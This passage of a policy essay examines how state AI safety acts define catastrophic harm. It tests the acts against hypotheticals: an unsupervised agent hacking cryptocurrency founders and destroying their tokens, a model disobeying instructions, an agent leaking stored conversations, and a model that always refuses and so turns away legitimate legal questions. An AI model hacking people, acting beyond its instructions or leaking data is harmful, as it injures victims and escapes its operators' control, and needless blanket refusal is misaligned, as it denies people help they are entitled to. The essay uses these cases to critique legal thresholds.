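The numeric definition would wrongly count a loss that exists mostly on paper as a catastrophe. Suppose an unsupervised agent hacks the founders of a cryptocurrency and destroys their tokens. Hardly anyone trades the currency, but multiplying the last price by the number of lost tokens gives $1.1 billion. The acts exclude a fall in the value of company shares, but they have no similar rule for tokens.

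Developers can test models for the hacking skill needed in both this case and the hospital attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests estimating how much harm would happen without AI, how much a model would add, and how the added harm rises with the model's test scores. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people from 1% to 3%, it would add 1.2 expected deaths a year. The state acts do not specify whether a 2-percentage-point increase is a "material" risk.

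The named-harms list would raise the most false alarms. S. 2938 defines a loss-of-control scenario to include any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A chatbot that answers in Spanish after its operator told it to use English would qualify. A developer can easily measure how often a model disobeys instructions, but every model sometimes does, so that rate would be a poor measure of danger. The developer would learn more by recording which instructions the model breaks and what happens next.

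The institutions clause could treat a labor dispute as a catastrophe. New York bans strikes by public employees. If the state's court clerks used a model to organize a two-week walkout that closed every courtroom in the state, the act would be unlawful and the damage both severe and widespread. A developer could test whether a model helps people plan to shut down a court, but a model that always refused would also turn away union members asking for legal advice. Requiring the damage to be long-lasting as well would exclude the strike, but also a government's three-month shutdown of the courts.

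The people-affected test would count a single death. If a model wrongly told a patient to stop taking a heart medicine and the patient died, the harm would be grave and permanent. Developers can test medical advice against doctors' answers. They can also test for the leak by giving an agent a storage system of invented conversations, assigning it thousands of routine maintenance tasks and checking whether it makes the files public. But a legislature would still need to set a minimum number of victims for permanent harms. If it chose more than 50, it would restore the state acts' casualty threshold, except that people who permanently lost an important right would count alongside the dead and injured.
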